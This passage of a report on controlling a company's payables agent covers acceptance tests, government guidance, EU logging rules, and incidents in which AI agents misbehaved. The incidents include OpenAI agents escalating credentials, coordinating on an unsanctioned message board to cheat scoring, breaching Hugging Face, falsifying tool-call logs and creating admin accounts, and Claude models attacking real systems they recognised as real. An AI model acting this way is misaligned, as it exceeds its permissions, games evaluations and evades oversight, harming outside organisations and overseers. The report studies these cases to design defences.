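| Return to the previous release | It runs within 15 minutes, its manifest matches, and revoked permissions stay revoked |
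| Choose a past payment at random | A clerk finds the agent, release, person represented and source of each value within ten minutes |
| Alter one old log record | The next hourly check detects it |
| Disconnect the log | The payment service holds new payments |
| Return an unexpected model name | The agent can no longer queue payments |

The first test has two conditions because a company could easily meet the time limit by cancelling a key that other programs share. The test should also include every gateway and every server the agent runs on, or it would miss the extra copy in the rehearsal.

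If the model decides which account to use, no failures in the 60-invoice test is still compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. If ordinary code takes the account from the supplier's record, testing one invoice is nearly as informative as testing 60, so the company should focus on looking for ways to bypass that code.

The prompt and bank-detail tests should run for every release, and the others perhaps every quarter. After a real incident, the October practices call for checking that the monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work before the agent restarts. They also suggest replaying the agent's actions from the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

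### NIST's overlays and OWASP's list

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST published a concept paper for AI overlays in August 2025 under the name COSAiS. It renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order replaced "AI" with "SI" in government documents.

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. Only the overlay for predictive AI has reached an outline, which NIST released for discussion in January 2026. The pump maker therefore has no NIST overlay to check its tests against. It can use the existing catalogue, which has controls for audit records, configuration changes and incident response tests, but it has to work out for itself how they apply to an agent.

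OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Otsuka and colleagues find that the list gives guidelines for mitigating ten major risks but defines no identity protocol, and that companies cannot derive concrete controls from it. The list is still useful for choosing which attacks to rehearse.

### Government guidance in 2026

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners came out on 1 May, and the US practices followed in October. Both are voluntary. They cover much of the same ground as the pump maker's tests:

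| Subject | Five-country guidance, May | US practices, October |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an agent | Ways to interrupt it during a task | Ways to block or terminate it rapidly |
| Tracing an action | Unified logs, with tool use in readable form | Time-stamped logs that allow investigators to reconstruct each tool call |
| Protecting the log | No write access for agents; human approval before deletion | Tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot reach |
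| Restoring a release | Versioning and rollback | Rebuilding from verified models, software and tool settings |
| Practising | Tested incident response procedures | Drills and severity scores |

The five-country guidance sets no time limits for these measures, so a company has to choose its own. It also advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can queue €10,000 payments is hard to describe that way. If the pump maker follows this advice, the agent should only prepare drafts for a clerk to release.

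The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. They focus on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. According to National Law Review, actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed. The false invoice in the rehearsal would therefore probably be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so the pump maker should not limit its logging or drills to control incidents.

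TechRadar criticises this definition because the practices recommend monitoring the model, its software, the host and the network, but not identities and access tokens. Companies that use agents act through those identities and tokens, and other systems keep the logs. Mitiga may benefit from this argument, but it has merit, because the agent's identity and token ID in the pump maker's log connect a payment to one copy of the agent. The practices do partly address credentials. National Law Review lists revoking the credentials an agent accessed among them, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the document refers to a separate government report on protecting identity tokens.

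In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a standard for agents in government. The agency's *Agentic AI addendum* covers kill switches, rollback and restoring the last known safe state. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to log actions and outcomes, set alerts for unusual behaviour and be able to halt an agent.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

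Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a binding rule on logs for high-risk systems only. Providers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

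These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

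Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list, so the payables agent probably falls outside the rule. That could change if the company used the same agent to rank job applicants.

A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Records of each release would help a company show when its system changed and by how much. A company outside the high-risk areas can still use six months as a reasonable minimum for keeping its logs, if privacy law allows it.

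### How many companies do this

There is little independent evidence of how many companies use these controls. The industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues repeat suggest that many companies could not pass the first acceptance test because their agents share API keys. The figures do not show how many companies keep tamper-evident logs, record their prompts or rehearse incidents.

Measurements of running systems are more reliable than questionnaire answers. The survey of live MCP servers, for example, tested whether each server required authentication. Outsiders cannot test a company's internal logs this way, so similar figures for logging would require audits.

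Incident reports provide some indirect evidence. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026 of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluations, and says about half reached an outside party. Its author counts more than 80. These figures come from organisations that build agents and had reason to watch them closely, so they are weak evidence about agents in an ordinary accounts department. It would be more useful to ask companies when they last disabled an agent as a test, how long it took, and what else stopped working.

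## What the controls do when the agent itself misbehaves

The rehearsal at the pump maker began with a false invoice, but an agent can also exceed its task without any attacker. It might be pursuing a goal recklessly or have learned in training that cheating gets results. The company usually can't tell which, so asking what access the agent used is more useful. The agent may misuse access it was given, use credentials nobody gave it, or combine its access with that of other agents.

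### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access but could install software packages through an internal server. Many of the agents shared a credential for that server by design.

In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the server to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused the server to fail, OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials. It also removed the shared credential from new work. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents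 had found another way through the server to the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board they had built on the server. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact the report.

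The agents used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, which process uploaded datasets, and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one worker to having administrator access in several groups of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and rebuilt the compromised machines.

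### Claude models in real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each case, a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company as a security exercise. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected.

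| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | No, although its reasoning identified the company as real |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |
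| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | It had tried to abort the task earlier but could not |

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and took reckless actions to complete the task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, it still attacked them, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

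### What each control still limits

| Case | Identity | Scope | Revocation | Version control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misuses valid access | Shows which agent acted | Caps the damage | Stops further actions | Tests may reveal the behaviour before release |
| The agent uses found credentials | The log may show the credential's owner instead | The found credential's limits apply | Only the issuer can cancel the credential | Tests can include a planted credential |
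| Several agents combine access | Shows each agent's part, if staff join the logs | Each limit holds, but the group can do more than any member | Has to reach every agent involved | A fault in one release affects all its copies |

The identity column is reliable only if the log is accurate. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a tool call, mostly in small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Either way, the pump maker should rely on the payment service's record, which the agent cannot write.

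### Misusing valid access

Suppose the payables agent is instructed to clear the queue by the end of the day, but nobody has entered the purchase order for one Harlow Seals invoice. The agent could match the invoice to a different open order from the same supplier. The payment would go to the correct account and stay within the limit, so the payment service would allow it. The agent's identity would help an auditor trace the payment later, and revoking its credentials would prevent the next one, but the company might already have paid for goods it never received.

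A permission can also have uses that nobody considered when granting it. According to METR, OpenAI's agents could post on the message board with only the minimal permissions for installing packages. A €10,000 cap works whatever the agent intends, so NHI Mgmt Group, which sells training in this field, overstates the problem when it argues that least privilege was designed for users whose intent is known when they receive access. But somebody still has to think of every harmful use that remains below the cap.

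Tasks that cannot be completed seem to make misuse more likely. Of the 898 tasks in the test, the 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The pump maker can reduce this risk by letting its agent pass an invoice to a clerk and counting that as a correct result. Its release tests should include invoices with no matching order, as Anthropic now tests its models on an exercise with no permitted solution.

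The model version matters too. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports from a preliminary experiment that using the system prompt and software from its Codex product could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure to under 1% of their earlier rate, but this figure does not show how often the attempts still occurred. These results support testing the complete release, but a company could not accept a 30% failure rate and rely on the prompt to prevent the remaining failures.

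### Using credentials nobody gave the agent

The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The Hugging Face attack involved the same problem on a larger scale. On 10 July an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. An agent's real reach is therefore larger than its register entry suggests:

```
reach = permissions granted to the agent
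      + permissions of every usable credential it can find
```

Giving the payables agent a narrower token reduces only the access that token provides. To reduce the access the agent could get through stray credentials, the company has to remove those credentials and make any it cannot remove less useful, for example by tying tokens to private keys.

Narrow scope can still limit what an agent can do with a credential it has found. In one part of the attack, a GPT-5.6 agent obtained a Hugging Face server's temporary credentials. They let it read information about that server, but its requests for wider listings and stored secrets were refused. This did not protect the whole system, because other agents found stronger credentials elsewhere and gained administrator access.

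The company running an agent often can't revoke the credentials the agent has found. On 20 July OpenAI had to ask Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had discovered during its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this led OpenAI to realise the two companies were dealing with the same incident. A smaller company might have no contact at the issuer, or might not know which credentials its agent had used.

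A stolen signing key is worse still, because whoever holds it can make new tokens after a company cancels the existing ones. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to make a new administrator token. To stop this, the company has to replace the key, which also invalidates legitimate tokens signed with it. The pump maker should keep its token service's signing key in separate hardware that never releases it, and rehearse replacing it.

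### Combining access

Suppose the pump maker removes the payables agent's email tool but still lets it read supplier contracts. A marketing agent can email outsiders but cannot read contracts, and both agents can write to a shared folder:

```
payables agent:              read contracts
marketing agent:             send external email
both, with a shared folder:  send contracts to outsiders
```

Neither agent exceeds its own permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that a package installation, a credential lookup and an outbound request each look ordinary alone. A monitor has to examine the sequence to detect the breach. At the pump maker, the monitor has to follow a contract from the first agent to the second, even though the two have separate identities and logs.

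OpenAI's agents divided work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gave the others useful information. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

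Sharing also makes rare discoveries more dangerous. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Each success would release only one agent if the agents were isolated, but with a message board, the rest could copy the method.

When the pump maker calculates an agent's reach, it should treat agents that can write to the same place as one group. Separate folders would reduce what they can combine, and the shared daily payment limit would still hold even if they cooperated. Separate identities help only if the shared service uses them to keep the agents' work apart. OpenAI's package server did not do this, and agents built a second message board after OpenAI removed the shared credential.

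Revocation also has to cover the whole group of agents. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that every job using the responsible family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. A company that knows which release each agent runs can search for all the affected agents at once, including those that have not yet misbehaved.

The evidence for this kind of cooperation comes mainly from one incident. OpenAI had trained the research model behind that incident to be persistent and to work with other agents. Anthropic found no coordination in its four incidents, which all involved agents working alone. Two office agents can combine their access by accident if one leaves confidential text where the other will use it, but it would be wrong to assume that they will start conspiring.

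### Test environments and business systems

Several of these facts come from unusual tests, in which the agents were asked to break into software and lacked the safeguards of released products. Some OpenAI agents could reason for far longer than its products allow, and Anthropic's prompts described real surroundings as simulated. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells the model, and its pre-release checks had missed behaviour this severe.

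The weaknesses the agents exploited also exist outside tests. Hugging Face was running a normal business. In Anthropic's incidents, the models used weak passwords, exposed credentials and services that required no login. When Anthropic reached two of the first three affected organisations, neither had noticed the intrusion. A payables agent can also face an impossible task, share a server with other agents or have internet access that nobody intended.

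Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI paused a deployment after incidents that included an agent handling a credential in a way that avoided detection. OpenAI then built monitoring for whole sequences of actions and replayed earlier incidents before restoring limited access. The deployment was closer to business use than the security tests, although it still involved OpenAI's own staff and systems.

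OpenAI received an alert two weeks before its agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems, but the on-call staff did not stop the test. It now expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. The pump maker could similarly suspend the agent's payments whenever an alert remains unresolved for 30 minutes. This would cause some needless delays, but it would limit the decision time in the exposure sum.

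### Cyera's collection of incidents

Damage in ordinary companies would be better evidence than security tests. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from incident databases, the press and online forums, covering September 2023 to May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 filtered and grouped the records, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which autonomous systems caused harm without an outside attacker.

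One user told a coding agent to close a cryptocurrency position, and the agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, between the user's accounts. Another agent deleted and recreated part of a production environment at Amazon Web Services while troubleshooting, causing an outage of about 13 hours. Both agents did damage with access they already had. The largest group of cases, with 65, involves deleted data or code.

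The total of 188 cases is much less reliable than the individual examples. Halamish and Tokarev describe the cases once as harm without an attacker and elsewhere as behaviour involving production environments, and their three main categories add up to 218. They include stranded robotaxis and a chatbot whose customer records were exposed by badly configured storage, which have little to do with an office agent's permissions. They also write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although its founder had reported that Railway recovered it.

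Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data security company whose *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes a product for controlling agents. Cyera therefore benefits if the problem looks large. But companies often keep such incidents private, so the true number could be higher. The collection shows that agents can cause serious damage without an attacker, but not how often they do. Measuring the frequency would also require counting the agents that worked normally.

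### Whether permissions offer false comfort

The Hugging Face attack gives sceptics good reason to distrust permissions. Capable agents look for new routes, and each restriction covers only the routes that people know about. OpenAI revoked credentials and rebuilt its package server, yet its agents were back on the internet within three days. They had also attacked the system that issued permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* claims to confine even a fully hijacked agent, but it assumes that the token service and enforcement points are secure and correctly built. The claim does not hold for an agent that can break into either one.

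Limits outside the model do not depend on its intentions. For example, a payment service that compares an account number with a list doesn't read the model's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot affect the result. By contrast, Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that exposed credentials made much of the Hugging Face incident possible. It recommends the familiar remedies of least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities.

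The reply is stronger for the payables agent than for the agents in OpenAI's test. Those agents could run commands, write programs and install packages, which gave them many ways to search for flaws. The payables agent can only fill in the fields of a few tools. If it also had a command line, the company would need to isolate the machine it runs on as well as limit its payment permissions.

Even then, one control is not enough, and OpenAI recommends several independent ones for each security goal. If two controls each had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. But if both accepted tokens signed with the same key, someone who stole that key could defeat both. The pump maker's bank could provide a more independent check by holding payments to new accounts until a clerk confirms them through a login that no agent can use.

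A company that treats permissions as proof that an agent is contained therefore has a false sense of security. Permissions are still useful because they reduce the damage from ordinary errors and force a more capable agent to find an additional flaw, but the company must also watch for attempts to get around them.

### Secrets in files, open networks and self-granted permissions

Three common mistakes can make the other controls almost useless. The first is leaving secrets in files the agent can read. If the agent finds a key, it gains that key's permissions, and its actions may appear under the key owner's name. The key still works even if staff disable the agent's identity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells outside testers to keep the keys for its models outside the environment where the agent runs. Before connecting its agent, the pump maker should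 search for keys in everything the agent can read, including old logs.

The second mistake is open network access, which lets an agent bypass the gateway that checks its calls, find credentials that strangers have exposed, and send confidential data out. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. A list of approved destinations is not enough, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server they were allowed to use. An engineer should test whether any approved service forwards requests elsewhere.

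The third is letting agents administer their own permissions. An agent that can create accounts can use them to keep its access after the company revokes its original identity. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Agents had also changed network settings, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent agents from changing their own network boundaries.

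At the pump maker, no agent should be able to create an account, grant a permission, change a network rule or edit the register. A person should make those changes with a credential stored where agents cannot reach it. The directory should also alert staff whenever a new administrator account appears. If an agent created the account, staff must disable that agent and also find every account and token created through the new administrator account.
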